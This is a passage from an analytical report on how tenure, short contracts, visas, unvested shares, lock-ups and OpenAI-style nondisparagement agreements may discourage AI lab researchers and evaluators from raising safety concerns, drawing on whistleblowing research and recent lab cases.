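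The raw totals also don't show how much safer tenure makes people. Burgess emphasises that most of those who lost jobs, 32 of the 48 (about two-thirds), were neither tenured nor on the tenure track. But Benjamin found that about 70% of all US faculty positions were outside the tenure system in 2007, so these staff's share of the job losses is about what their numbers would predict. Tenure probably protects people more than this comparison suggests. A university can quietly decline to renew a lecturer's contract, and the case may never reach a database. Tenured professors may also speak up more often, which would give them more chances to get into trouble.

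Burgess's list of what makes an academic vulnerable includes having a renewable contract, looking for a new job, and working in a department that might close. Breaking a rule is also dangerous, because it gives the university a separate reason to act. In 2022 Princeton dismissed a tenured classicist after reopening an investigation into a past relationship with a student, for which it had already disciplined him. He claimed the real reason was his public criticism of diversity initiatives. Burgess finds this plausible but notes that the university could not have acted without the earlier offence.

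Tenure doesn't protect academics who want to move to another university. In 2023 Texas A&M hired Kathleen McElroy, a tenured professor elsewhere, to run its revived journalism programme. Administrators, alumni and members of the university's governing board then complained about her, and she withdrew. The university later paid her a $1 million settlement. Honeycutt uses the case to illustrate what a quarter of faculty fear, but McElroy never lost her existing tenured job.

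Most tenured professors probably overestimate their chance of dismissal. They may still be right to keep quiet, because their fears about smaller penalties, which no database records, may be accurate. Burgess accepts that fear of losing invitations and standing is one reason people hold back, and that silence can sometimes help a career. But he also argues that each silent professor makes it harder for others to speak, because an opinion looks more outrageous when hardly anyone expresses it.

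### Taking risks in research

Burgess believes that boldness is rewarded more than academics realise, because most papers get few citations and a handful get a huge number. Suppose a safe project would earn 10 citations, while a risky one has an equal chance of earning 5 or 20. The risky project averages 12.5, so someone who always chooses risky projects should earn more citations over a long career. Tenure helps because researchers can survive the failures. Without it, someone whose first two risky projects earn 5 citations each may not get to try a third.

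Dissent doesn't bring the same rewards as adventurous research. A researcher whose experiment fails loses time and perhaps a grant, but doesn't usually make an enemy. Someone who accuses a colleague of fraud makes an enemy even if the accusation is correct, and may gain nothing professionally. Tenure could therefore lead to more adventurous research without leading to more whistleblowing.

Burgess's examples don't show how often boldness succeeds, because most of them are people who succeeded. Katalin Karikó worked on messenger RNA for years while colleagues and her university discouraged her, and later shared a Nobel Prize after her work made Covid-19 vaccines possible. Researchers who persisted just as bravely with an idea that failed are much harder to find.

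### What might carry over to AI labs

Most of the evidence on professors concerns politics and controversial research, where the pressure often comes from students, colleagues or politicians. A safety researcher who objects to a launch is criticising her own employer's decision, and the employer may lose money if she is right. Protection from dismissal could therefore matter more at a lab than at a university. The closest parallels in the academic evidence are the dilemmas about reporting a colleague and the questions about speaking in meetings or to administrators. There, many professors expect to stay silent even with tenure.

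A lab could also penalise a researcher while keeping her on full pay, by moving her off the newest model so that she can no longer study it. A historian whose department shuns her, by contrast, can still go to the archive. A guarantee modelled on tenure would therefore have to cover a safety researcher's access and duties as well as her salary. Even then, it would not protect her chances of being hired by a rival lab.

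The length of probation matters too. If Fuller is right that long probation teaches caution, researchers at a lab that offered security only after seven years would spend those years being careful, and the technology might have changed completely by the time they were protected. Brown and Kurland note that civil servants, police officers and schoolteachers rarely wait more than three years for comparable protection. A shorter wait gives an employer less time to judge someone, but it also makes the person less likely to get used to keeping quiet.

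Other countries protect academic speech without offering a job for life. Britain ended tenure for academics appointed or promoted after November 1987, but the same law lets them express controversial or unpopular views without fear of losing their jobs. A lab could more easily promise its staff similar protection than permanent posts. But employers seldom admit to punishing speech, which weakens such a promise. Under rules like those for tenured professors, OpenAI would have had to prove in a fair hearing that Korbak, Wang and Balesni had committed the breach of trust it alleged.

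## Do short contracts and fear of losing the job keep people quiet?

Professors with and without tenure may differ in temperament as well as job security, so comparing them can't show how much security matters. A better test would change how much people lose when they lose a job, while keeping everything else about them the same. Changes in unemployment benefits come close to this. The benefits replace part of a person's lost wages, and each US state sets its own, so a state occasionally makes dismissal noticeably easier or harder to bear for everyone who works there.

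### When losing a job costs less

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied how workplace safety complaints changed after large increases in unemployment benefits. In the model of the decision to speak, higher benefits lower *L*, the loss that follows retaliation. They don't directly change *q*, because managers are as free to fire people as before, and higher benefits shouldn't make workplaces more dangerous. So if employees complain more after benefits rise, the most likely explanation is that the cost of losing their jobs had kept some of them quiet.

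The benefit increases led employees to file more complaints with the regulator. They also led the regulator to find more violations and impose more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were probably about real hazards.

The effect came mostly from firms with poor employee relations, weak internal controls or weak monitoring, where Heese and Pérez-Cavazos thought retaliation was more likely. This fits the model, in which reducing *L* matters less to people who think retaliation is unlikely.

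The study probably missed most complaints, however. Sussek (2023), in *Minority Whistleblowers*, lists it among studies that looked only at cases where the regulator had acted or the employer had retaliated. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, inspects after only about three in ten tips to its federal programme, according to Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*. Complaints that lead to an inspection are likely to be stronger than average. The study is therefore good evidence that people make more complaints worth investigating when losing their job would be easier to bear, but it can't show how many more weak complaints they also make.

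### When losing a job costs more

Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why Is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied the opposite change, a cut in unemployment benefits. In 2013 North Carolina reduced its maximum weekly benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum period from 26 weeks to 20, which halved the most a person could claim, from about $14,000 to $7,000. The state made the cut because its unemployment fund was running out of money, so it was probably not prompted by a change in how employers treated their staff.

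According to Dahl and Knepper, at least one US worker in 28 experiences sexual harassment each year, but only one in 11,000 files a formal charge with the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, or roughly one victim in 400. Nobody can count the charges people are too afraid to file, so Dahl and Knepper examined filed charges instead. Someone who could easily find another job may report fairly mild harassment, while someone who can't afford to lose her job may wait until it becomes unbearable. If people become more afraid of losing their jobs, the milder cases should disappear first, and a larger share of the remaining charges should have merit.

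After the cut, the share of North Carolina's charges with merit rose by seven percentage points relative to other states, an increase of more than 30%. A charge counted as having merit if the agency found reasonable cause, the company settled, or the employee withdrew it in return for some benefit.

An invented example shows why this could be bad news. Suppose employees file 100 charges a year, of which 22 have merit. After a benefit cut, they file only 62, of which 18 have merit. The share with merit rises from 22% to 29%, but four people with good cases stay silent. Greater security could therefore bring in more complaints with merit, as Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found, while lowering their share of the total.

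The same could happen at an AI lab. If staff send the compliance department three reports a year and all three are serious, they may be too frightened to report anything smaller. That would be a particular problem in safety research, where the first sign of danger may be an odd test result that nobody can yet explain.

Dahl and Knepper assume that the harassment didn't get worse. If managers behaved worse because they knew their staff couldn't afford to leave, the share of serious charges would have risen even if nobody had become more reluctant to report. But the same pattern appeared when jobs were scarce. Between 2000 and 2015, each extra percentage point of unemployment in a state and industry raised the share of charges with merit by 0.5% to 0.7%. The effect was stronger in workplaces with more male managers, perhaps because victims there expected less sympathy.

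The sums in these studies are tiny compared with what a lab employee could lose. North Carolina cut benefits by at most $7,000 per claimant, which is 0.35% of the $2 million at stake for the researcher in the earlier worked example, so a change in state benefits would hardly affect her decision. If such small sums influence what other workers report, the much larger sums at labs may influence researchers too. But the effect won't grow in proportion to the money, because $7,000 can decide whether a low-paid worker keeps her home.

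### How much people fear retaliation

Employees have some reason to be afraid. Dahl and Knepper cite research by Boone and colleagues finding that workers who report accidents are more likely to lose their jobs afterwards. Retaliation also featured in 72% of sexual harassment cases in 2015, up from 52% in 2000.

Limits on firing seem to make workplaces safer. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied US states that stopped employers from firing people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Injuries fell substantially, and the spread of these rules explains 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. Some of the benefit may have come from the compensation claims, though, because an employer that has to pay for each injury has a reason to fix a machine even if nobody reports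 it.

Telling people how to report may not be enough if they are afraid. OSHA usually issues a press release about a company only when the fine is above a threshold, typically $40,000. Heese and Leonelli used this rule to compare counties where a fine led to a press release with counties in the same state where a smaller fine did not. Across the 554 press releases they studied, tips about nearby facilities in the same industry rose by about 15% for six months after a release. The increase came mainly from heavily unionized states, and Heese and Leonelli took this as a sign that fear of retaliation had weakened the effect elsewhere.

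But unions also help workers to recognise a violation and fill in the forms, so less fear may not be the explanation. New York is one of the most unionised states, yet in NELP's *Power and Voice at Work* (2021), 34% of its workers said possible retaliation could stop them from raising concerns about unsafe conditions, compared with 25% in the rest of the country. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and many may never have faced the choice.

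Many employees don't trust anonymity to protect them either. Heese and Leonelli cite a survey of almost 4,000 employees in which 59% believed their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously, and 28% had seen this happen or experienced it themselves. Anonymity is probably harder to keep in a small safety team than in a factory.

### Feeling insecure

Having a short contract is different from feeling insecure. Psychologists usually measure job insecurity by asking people how worried they are about losing their jobs. *Why do employees worry about their jobs?*, which combined results from 76 samples, found that permanent staff worry less on average. People also worried more when their organisation was changing, when it communicated badly, and when they weren't sure what their role was. The link between contracts and worry also varied with the unemployment rate. A permanent employee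 whose lab is reorganising its safety teams could feel less secure than a fellow who already has another job lined up.

Job insecurity clearly makes people unhappy, but its effect on what they do is less certain. *No security* (2002), another study that pooled earlier results, found that insecurity harmed people's health and attitudes to work but affected their behaviour only "to some extent", and more among manual workers than others. Sverke, Låstad and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of job insecurity and employee performance*, described earlier findings on performance as "somewhat mixed".

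The evidence about speaking up is mixed too. Among 232 employees going through organisational change, those who felt less secure spoke up less, even if they weren't especially sensitive to punishment. Other studies had different results, possibly because insecurity leads some people to stay quiet and others to offer lots of suggestions to show that they are worth keeping. These suggestions may not include warnings. For example, an insecure researcher could propose a faster way to run a safety test without mentioning that the model had failed it.

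It is also hard to tell from surveys of this kind what causes what. A bullying manager can make people feel insecure and keep quiet, even if the insecurity itself has no effect on what they say. Or someone may feel insecure because her manager has been cold since she complained last month, which would make insecure people look more outspoken even though the complaint came before the insecurity. The benefit studies mostly avoid these problems, because an employee's relationship with her manager doesn't determine what the state pays.

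### Do short-term staff have less to lose?

Route Fifty's *Covid Underscores Lack of Whistleblower Protections* (2022) quotes an anonymous contractor who had seen colleagues lose their jobs after speaking up and concluded that "whistleblowing is not going to pay my bills." This is only one person's account, but the disadvantage of insecure work is obvious. An employer can easily end the arrangement, and the worker may have no savings to fall back on.

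On the other hand, someone whose job ends in eight weeks can lose only eight weeks' pay from that job. Suppose a fellow at a lab earns $10,000 a month and has two months left. She wants the lab to repeat a safety test. As in the earlier example, a repeat is worth $1 million to her, and she would find the argument as unpleasant as losing $50,000. If she has no interest in staying, retaliation costs her only $20,000. But if she has a 50% chance of a permanent job there, which she values at $1 million more than her next best option, losing that chance costs her another $500,000.

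| Researcher | *q* | *L* | Expected loss | She speaks if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow who plans to leave | 0.30 | $20,000 | $6,000 | 6% |
| Fellow who hopes to stay | 0.30 | $520,000 | $156,000 | 21% |
| Fellow who hopes to stay and is easier to punish | 0.60 | $520,000 | $312,000 | 36% |
| Permanent employee with unvested shares | 0.30 | $2.0 million | $600,000 | 65% |

All three fellows in this example would speak up at a lower chance of success than the permanent employee would, even the fellow who is twice as likely to suffer retaliation. They won't necessarily speak up more often, because *p* may be much lower for them. A fellow may not know who decides on a launch, and senior staff may assume she has misunderstood something. If she has a 10% chance of persuading them and the permanent employee has a 70% chance, the employee will speak up and a fellow who hopes to stay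 will not.

The amounts are invented, and a different fellow might value the permanent job at far more. But the example suggests that a fellow's hopes for her next job matter more than the length of her current one. A lab could therefore make fellows more candid by telling them early whether they will get an offer. Whatever the decision, they would then have less reason to keep quiet to protect their chances.

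Many fellows will be tempted to wait until they are hired before raising concerns, much as untenured academics wait for tenure. By then the model they were worried about may have been released. They may also have received their first grant of unvested shares, which gives them a new reason to keep quiet.

Fellows also share some of the fears of permanent staff, such as being blacklisted by the industry, which worried many people in the Movchan Agency survey. Someone who owns no shares can still be blacklisted, and it may hurt her more if she has no track record to offset it. A fellow who wants a career in AI safety might therefore be cautious even if she doesn't want to stay at her current lab.

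It would help to compare fellows with permanent staff at the same lab who had seen similar problems, or to survey the same fellows before and after they learned whether they would get an offer. AIWI's planned survey of staff at six frontier labs could help if it recorded each person's type of contract. The answers would be more useful if it also asked whether they had ever found a problem worth reporting, since someone who stays for four months has less time to find one.

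### Evaluators who work for someone else

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that researchers at independent evaluation organisations often test a lab's models before release under a partnership rather than a paid contract. These researchers may discover that the lab has published only the flattering results, or that it designed a test that was bound to understate what the model could do. They may also see the lab release a model despite the serious risks they found.

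The lab can't fire these evaluators, but it can stop working with their organisation. An evaluator who exposes a misleading safety report might keep her job but cause twenty colleagues to lose access to the next model. Her managers may ask her to keep quiet even though they agree with her, because they think the organisation will do more good if it can continue testing. This pressure could silence even people who would willingly risk their own jobs.

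It would also be hard to prove that the lab had retaliated, because it can choose a different evaluator for its next model and say that it wanted different expertise. According to Gitau and colleagues, the whistleblower bill before the US Congress would cover a lab's own contractors but not the employees of an outside evaluator. A longer contract for the individual researcher wouldn't solve this problem, but a guarantee of access for her organisation might. An evaluator that works with several labs is in a stronger position than one that depends on a single lab.

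### Government staff

Researchers at government institutes also test someone else's models, but their employer usually depends less on any one lab's approval. When such a researcher tells her manager that a company's safeguards are weak, she is doing her job, and the company has no direct power over her pay. She risks more if she criticises the institute itself, for example for softening a report to stay on good terms with a lab.

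New US federal employees usually spend at least a year on probation, when their agency can dismiss them more easily. A researcher on a fixed term is similarly vulnerable when her contract is due for renewal. Public employees have stronger legal protection, but it is less useful to a researcher who can't show that she lost her job because of her criticism.

Some of these researchers will have good offers from labs. That makes it easier for them to criticise the institute, because they could leave, but harder to criticise the labs they may want to join. An institute that relies on short contracts may therefore get frank advice about its own management and more cautious advice about the companies it tests. Longer contracts would reduce this caution about companies, but only among researchers who intend to stay.

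### Researchers on visas

Foreign researchers can have more to lose than colleagues on identical contracts. Gitau and colleagues note that the bill in Congress does not address retaliation through a person's immigration status, which leaves "a powerful deterrent in place".

The closest evidence comes from much poorer workers. Grittner and Johnson's *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, as summarised by Dahl and Knepper, found that a US immigration enforcement programme made Hispanic workers less willing to complain about bad working conditions. Injury rates then rose, which suggests that real dangers were going unreported.

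Some of those workers may have feared that contacting any government agency would get a relative deported. An AI researcher with a valid visa has less reason to fear a regulator and better prospects of finding another employer. Her main danger is the 60-day deadline that H-1B holders generally face after losing a job, because few employers do the same kind of work.

So she may be willing to report a problem confidentially to a regulator but not to argue with her manager about it in a meeting. A lab could reduce the pressure by promising sponsored staff several months' paid notice, because the 60 days normally start only when the job ends.

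## Does unvested equity keep employees quiet?

In the earlier examples, unvested shares made up most of what a permanent lab employee would lose if her employer dismissed her. Unlike wages, shares can become far more valuable while an employee waits for them, and their value may depend on what she says about the company.

### What a leaver forfeits

In the earlier example, a lab promises a researcher 4,800 shares over four years. She gets 1,200 after one year and another 100 every month after that. If each share is worth $250 when she joins, the whole grant is worth $1.2 million. The table shows what she would forfeit by leaving at different times, first if the price stays at $250 and then if it doubles every year.

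| Months worked | Shares forfeited | Value if the price stays at $250 | Value if the price doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4,800 | $1.2 million | $2.3 million |
| 12 | 3,600 | $900,000 | $1.8 million |
| 24 | 2,400 | $600,000 | $2.4 million |
| 36 | 1,200 | $300,000 | $2.4 million |
| 47 | 100 | $25,000 | $380,000 |

If the share price stays flat, she has less to lose each month after the cliff. If it doubles every year, she has more to lose after three years than after one, even though two-thirds of the shares that were unvested at one year have since vested. Her potential loss grows whenever the price rises faster than her remaining shares vest. For that to happen, the price must rise by about 3% a month at the one-year mark and about 9% a month at the three-year mark. People at a fast-growing lab may therefore find it no easier to speak up as they become more senior, particularly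 if the lab keeps giving them new grants.

A researcher who wants to stay has to consider everything she would lose if the lab dismissed her, but for one who already plans to resign in protest, the next vesting date matters more. If she resigns after twelve months instead of eleven, she leaves with $300,000 in shares at the original price. Waiting a thirteenth month adds only $25,000. The cliff gives her a strong reason to postpone her resignation until the twelfth month, and by then the lab may have launched the model she objects to.

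### Protecting the share price

An employee may also stay quiet because she doesn't want the shares she already owns to lose value. An early employee might have $20 million in vested shares and none left to vest. The lab normally can't take those shares back, although Kokotajlo faced that threat at OpenAI. But if her public warning cut the share price by 5%, she would lose $1 million.

The same fall matters much less to the researcher in the table. After a year in which the price doubled, her vested shares are worth $600,000, so she would lose $30,000 on them. Dismissal would cost her $1.8 million in unvested shares. Newer staff therefore have more reason to worry about losing their shares than about a fall in the price, and the reverse is true for long-serving staff.

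Anonymity and laws against retaliation can make a researcher less likely to lose her unvested shares, but they don't protect the share price, which would fall just as far after a warning if nobody found out who gave it. Resigning doesn't protect her from that fall either, unless she also sells her shares.

Owning shares could sometimes make people more willing to speak up inside the company. If a researcher thinks a model will cause a disaster and ruin the lab, she has a financial reason to get the model fixed first. We might therefore expect staff with a lot of shares to argue hard in meetings and say little in public. They may also worry that colleagues, who own shares too, would resent them for any financial loss.

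### Stock options and accounting fraud

The best-known evidence on equity and silence comes from companies accused of falsifying their accounts. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines the stock options these companies gave to ordinary staff. An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. If the fixed price is $20 and the shares trade at $30, the holder can make $10 on each one. If somebody exposes a fraud and the shares fall to $20, using the option that day would earn nothing, while someone who owns a share would have lost only a third of its value.

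Call and colleagues used shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2011 to find 784 cases of alleged misreporting at 663 companies. According to Columbia Business School (2016), where co-author Rajgopal worked, they compared these companies with all those in a large database of executive pay that had not faced such an allegation.

According to Posner's (2016) summary of the results, the companies accused of misreporting granted ordinary staff options over an average of 2.49% of their shares while the misreporting was going on, compared with 1.62% at the other companies. The accused companies' average was 2.17% before the misreporting began and 1.67% after it became public.

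Among companies accused of misreporting, those where no employee blew the whistle had granted staff options over 2.44% of their shares during the misreporting, compared with 1.37% at those where one did. Call and colleagues concluded that companies were giving staff a reason to keep quiet.

However, the companies chose how many options to grant, so something else about them could explain the pattern. A company that exaggerates its profits may convince its staff that the shares will keep rising. Options then become a cheap way to pay employees, even if no manager is thinking about whistleblowers. Companies that grant many options may also be younger and have more loyal staff, who would be reluctant to report anything however they were paid.

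It is also unclear why a company would give options to thousands of people to silence the few who knew about the fraud. Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the study, called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". Call and colleagues also described it as circumstantial, because they could not observe why anyone stayed silent. In Columbia's press release, Rajgopal went further than the study can establish, saying that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can make employees less likely to report wrongdoing.

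The comparison also rests on few whistleblowers. *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud* (Morris, 2017) reports that they came forward at only about 10% of the companies, or fewer than 70. On the other hand, the study could only include companies that had been caught. If options silenced everyone at a company and the fraud never came out, the sample would miss it, and the study would understate the effect.

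Later research supports the idea that options change how ordinary staff behave. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when companies gave these staff more options, the companies also did more to make their profits look good. They did this by changing real business decisions, such as when to spend money, rather than by adjusting the accounts. The link was weaker in companies that outsiders monitored closely, and it was not explained by a shortage of cash or an overvalued share price. But changing a spending decision to please investors is very different from hiding a danger.

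### What happens in experiments

An experiment can avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning the kind of shares people have. In an early draft of *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 people who had received stock options to read about a manager who discovers an accounting fraud. Options make up about 80% of the manager's yearly pay. In some versions, a quarter of the options vest the next day, and in others none vest for four years. The options are also either valuable or worthless at the current share price. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline.

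They were most willing to report it when valuable options were about to vest, with an average rating of 6.04. We would expect the opposite if people kept quiet to protect money that was nearly theirs. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people think more clearly about losses that are close. Some participants may also have planned to sell their shares before reporting. Of those whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell after discovering the fraud, and most of the participants who were asked whether this was legal knew it wasn't. But people who planned to sell were no more likely to report the fraud than people who didn't.

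Option holders as a whole gave an average rating of 5.69, and a comparison group of salaried employees gave 5.85, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Scheetz and colleagues took this as support for Sloan's doubts, but the support is weak because 57% of the comparison group had also held stock options at some point. The anonymous hotline also removed much of the risk of being fired, and therefore of losing unvested equity. Participants also had no real money at stake in the experiment.

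Another experiment, in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018), compared managers who could sell their shares freely with managers who held restricted stock, which limits selling. Restricted stock made managers more likely to report wrongdoing if there was a large reward for doing so, but could discourage them otherwise. These experiments suggest that equity's effect on whistleblowing depends on when people can sell and what else they stand to gain.

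Reporting a lab's safety problems may also affect its share price less than exposing accounting fraud would. Staff who expose false accounts remove what was holding up the share price, but a researcher who says that a test was too short may only delay a launch by a month, which might hardly affect the price.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon gave up all of his Anthropic shares when he resigned in September 2026. He had spent three years working on *pretraining*, not safety, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model first learns from a huge amount of text. He announced his resignation on September 8 in seven posts that accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

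A former Anthropic employee told Axios that he had been there for four months and that staff had to stay for six before any shares vested (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. His first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before Anthropic's stock market flotation. If his grant followed the usual four-year schedule, they would have been an eighth of it. Mills did not report what they were worth.

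Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, so he stood to lose money if his accusations lowered that company's value. His decision to speak out doesn't fit either financial motive for silence, because he could have kept some of his Anthropic shares by waiting two months and protected his OpenAI shares by criticising only Anthropic.

Coxon was dissenting rather than reporting wrongdoing, although the headline of the interview called him a whistleblower. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." A general warning like this reveals no confidential information. Someone who had seen a falsified test would have to worry about being sued as well as losing shares, so she might not behave as Coxon did.

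The post announcing his resignation had more than 115 million views by the next day, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the figure at 169 million by September 13. That was 28 times as many as when Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned from there. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), though Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make extreme predictions like his usually damage their own credibility.

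Giving up his shares may have made Coxon more convincing, but it probably doesn't explain why the posts spread so quickly. They had reached more than 100 million people before Mills reported what Coxon had given up.

Some of Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him in public without resigning. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Samuel Marks, another employee, wrote that AI could cause human extinction in the next few years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but published a plan to keep building.

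Hubinger and Marks probably had more to lose than Coxon, since they still had their jobs. But AI companies had often warned about the technology's dangers themselves, so the two may have expected their employer to tolerate the same warning from them. We can't tell from their posts whether they would have felt as free to criticise a particular launch.

Coxon's case shows that unvested shares don't silence everyone, but it can't show how many people they do silence, because nobody hears from researchers who decide to wait two more months and then lose interest in speaking out. Coxon may also have found it unusually easy to speak out. He had spent only a short time at Anthropic, and his OpenAI equity may have given him enough money to do without the new shares.

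Mills noted that other researchers who had resigned over safety, particularly at Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. They may have been waiting for their shares, or their concerns may have taken years to develop. The labs could check this in their own records. If people who resign and criticise the company are more likely to leave just after a vesting date than people who resign for other reasons, unvested shares are probably delaying criticism.

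### Vesting terms at the labs

Technology start-ups have traditionally made new employees wait a year for the first quarter of their shares, as Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* explains. OpenAI cut this wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's wait was six months, according to Coxon.

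Less is publicly known about vesting at Google DeepMind, but the lab differs from the others in that its parent company, Alphabet, has long been publicly traded and has many other businesses. A DeepMind researcher who criticises a model will probably have little effect on Alphabet's share price, and she can sell her vested shares without waiting for the company to arrange a sale. She still loses her unvested shares if Google dismisses her.

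OpenAI ended its vesting restriction for new hires partly so that they wouldn't avoid risks for fear of losing their jobs before any shares vested, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). The same reasoning applies to a new researcher who wants to criticise a launch. Competition for staff was probably a bigger reason for the change, though. Carta suggested that OpenAI would rather let somebody leave after six months with a large sum than fail to hire them.

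Abolishing the cliff offers limited help. In the earlier example, a researcher dismissed after eleven months would keep 1,100 shares instead of none, but she would still lose the other 3,700. After the first year, the change makes no difference. It mainly helps people like Coxon who want to leave early, because they no longer have to stay to receive their first shares.

A lab could do more by letting people it dismisses keep some of their unvested shares. Suppose our researcher loses her job after thirty months, with 1,800 shares still unvested. If the lab let dismissed staff keep the shares due to vest over the next year, she would lose only 600. The lab might reasonably exclude people it dismissed for serious misconduct, but it would need a fair way to decide who they were, so that it couldn't take critics' shares just by accusing them of misconduct.

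### Do share sales and flotation free people to speak?

Staff at a private company usually can't sell their shares unless the company arranges or permits a sale. A researcher may be worth millions on paper and still need her salary to pay the rent. If the company also decides who may sell, it has some power over critics even after their shares have vested.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also allowed some existing shareholders to sell in the offering. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors, other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading. Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price.

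An employee who sells $3 million of shares after her company goes public can live without her salary for a long time, and she no longer loses money on those shares if the price falls. Both should make it easier for her to speak up. But going public doesn't release her unvested shares, and it may make her more reluctant to lose them, because she will be able to sell them once they vest and any sale restrictions end.

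Most of Anthropic's other shares are under *lock-up*, an agreement that stops their owners from selling before a certain date. Owners can sell up to 303 million more from December 15, and the same number again from January 5. Another 353 million follow on January 19, and 353 million more on February 2. About 1.7 billion follow after the company publishes its annual results, with more over the next year. These figures include investors' shares, so they don't show how much of the stock belongs to staff.

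A lock-up gives people a reason to keep the share price high until they can sell. Unlike vesting, it can also affect people who have already left. A former Anthropic researcher whose lock-up ends in February might wait until March to criticize the company.

Holding the shares is risky in any case. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading and had fallen to $88.30 by the close on Friday, November 20. Someone with 10,000 locked-up shares had lost $232,000 on paper by then. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that shares in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, fell sharply in the six months after its flotation, which hurt employees who had kept theirs. Staff at Anthropic have good reason to sell early even if they never plan to criticise anyone, and once they have sold, they will have less reason to stay quiet.

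But a researcher who has just discovered a serious problem may not be able to sell. US law forbids employees to trade on important information that the public doesn't have. She can't legally sell her shares while the problem is secret, and if she reveals it, the price may fall before she can sell. Before she knows of any problem, she can arrange to sell shares on fixed dates, which largely avoids this dilemma. A lab that wanted candid safety researchers could encourage such arrangements.

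The effect on the share price may also be smaller than people fear. About ten weeks after Coxon's warning, investors still bought more than a billion Anthropic shares at $83 each, though nobody knows what they would have paid if he had kept quiet. Anthropic had also warned them in its filing that AI might pose "existential risks to humanity", according to a headline in The Straits Times. Some sceptics think AI companies use such warnings to make their products seem more powerful.

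Investors would probably react more strongly to proof that a lab had misled a regulator or hidden a failed test than to a general warning. Concern about the share price is therefore likely to discourage specific reports more, even though they are usually more useful for fixing the problem.

Going public may also change how vesting affects whether employees speak up. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022) found that longer vesting periods were associated with more whistleblowing in public companies but less in private ones. If the same were true at AI labs, Anthropic's unvested shares might have become less of an obstacle to reporting problems when the company went public. But the research covered other kinds of companies, so it may not apply to AI labs, and a researcher who fears dismissal still has the same number of shares to lose.

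Anthropic also planned to give employees other than its founders a special class of stock that carries votes on a few matters but has no financial value. This would give staff a little influence without giving them a reason to protect the share price. It would not let them overrule the founders, whose own special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

Researchers could test whether being able to sell shares makes people more outspoken by comparing what the same Anthropic employees say publicly before and after their shares come off lock-up. They would need to look at several lock-up dates, because a new model or a safety incident could also prompt people to speak. If employees became more critical each time their shares came off lock-up, but colleagues with nothing to sell did not, concern about the share price would be a likely explanation.

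## What do nondisparagement agreements do to former employees' speech?

A nondisparagement agreement can give a lab a way to punish a researcher for criticizing it after she has left. This can take away the freedom to speak that we might expect her to gain by leaving.

### OpenAI's exit papers

The best-known nondisparagement agreement is OpenAI's, which became public in May 2024, when several of the company's safety researchers were leaving. Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that former employees had to give up either their vested equity or their right to criticise the company.

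According to *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, under one line in OpenAI's employment contract, anyone who refused to sign a "general release" on leaving would lose even their vested profit participation units, the form of equity that OpenAI then gave its staff. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over things that have already happened, so even a careful new employee could not have learned from this line that the document would forbid her to criticise the company.

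She received the agreement when she left. It banned her from criticising OpenAI for the rest of her life and from admitting that the agreement existed. If she refused to sign or later broke the agreement, she could lose all her vested equity. She also had little time to find a lawyer and understand an unusual contract. In two cases that Vox described in a follow-up report, the offer expired after seven days.

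Suppose the researcher in the earlier examples leaves after thirty months with 3,000 vested shares, worth $750,000 at the original price. At most companies she would keep them whatever she said. Under OpenAI's terms, she could lose them if she refused to sign a nondisparagement agreement, or if she signed and later criticised the company. Signing might seem harmless if she had no complaints at the time, but she couldn't know what OpenAI would do in the next ten years.

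The ban on mentioning the agreement made former employees' silence harder for outsiders to interpret. Suppose ten people sign the agreement and leave a lab, and six think its safety testing is sound while four think it is poor. A journalist who calls them may hear six favourable opinions and four refusals to comment. The four can't explain why they won't talk, so the journalist may conclude that they are busy or have nothing to add.

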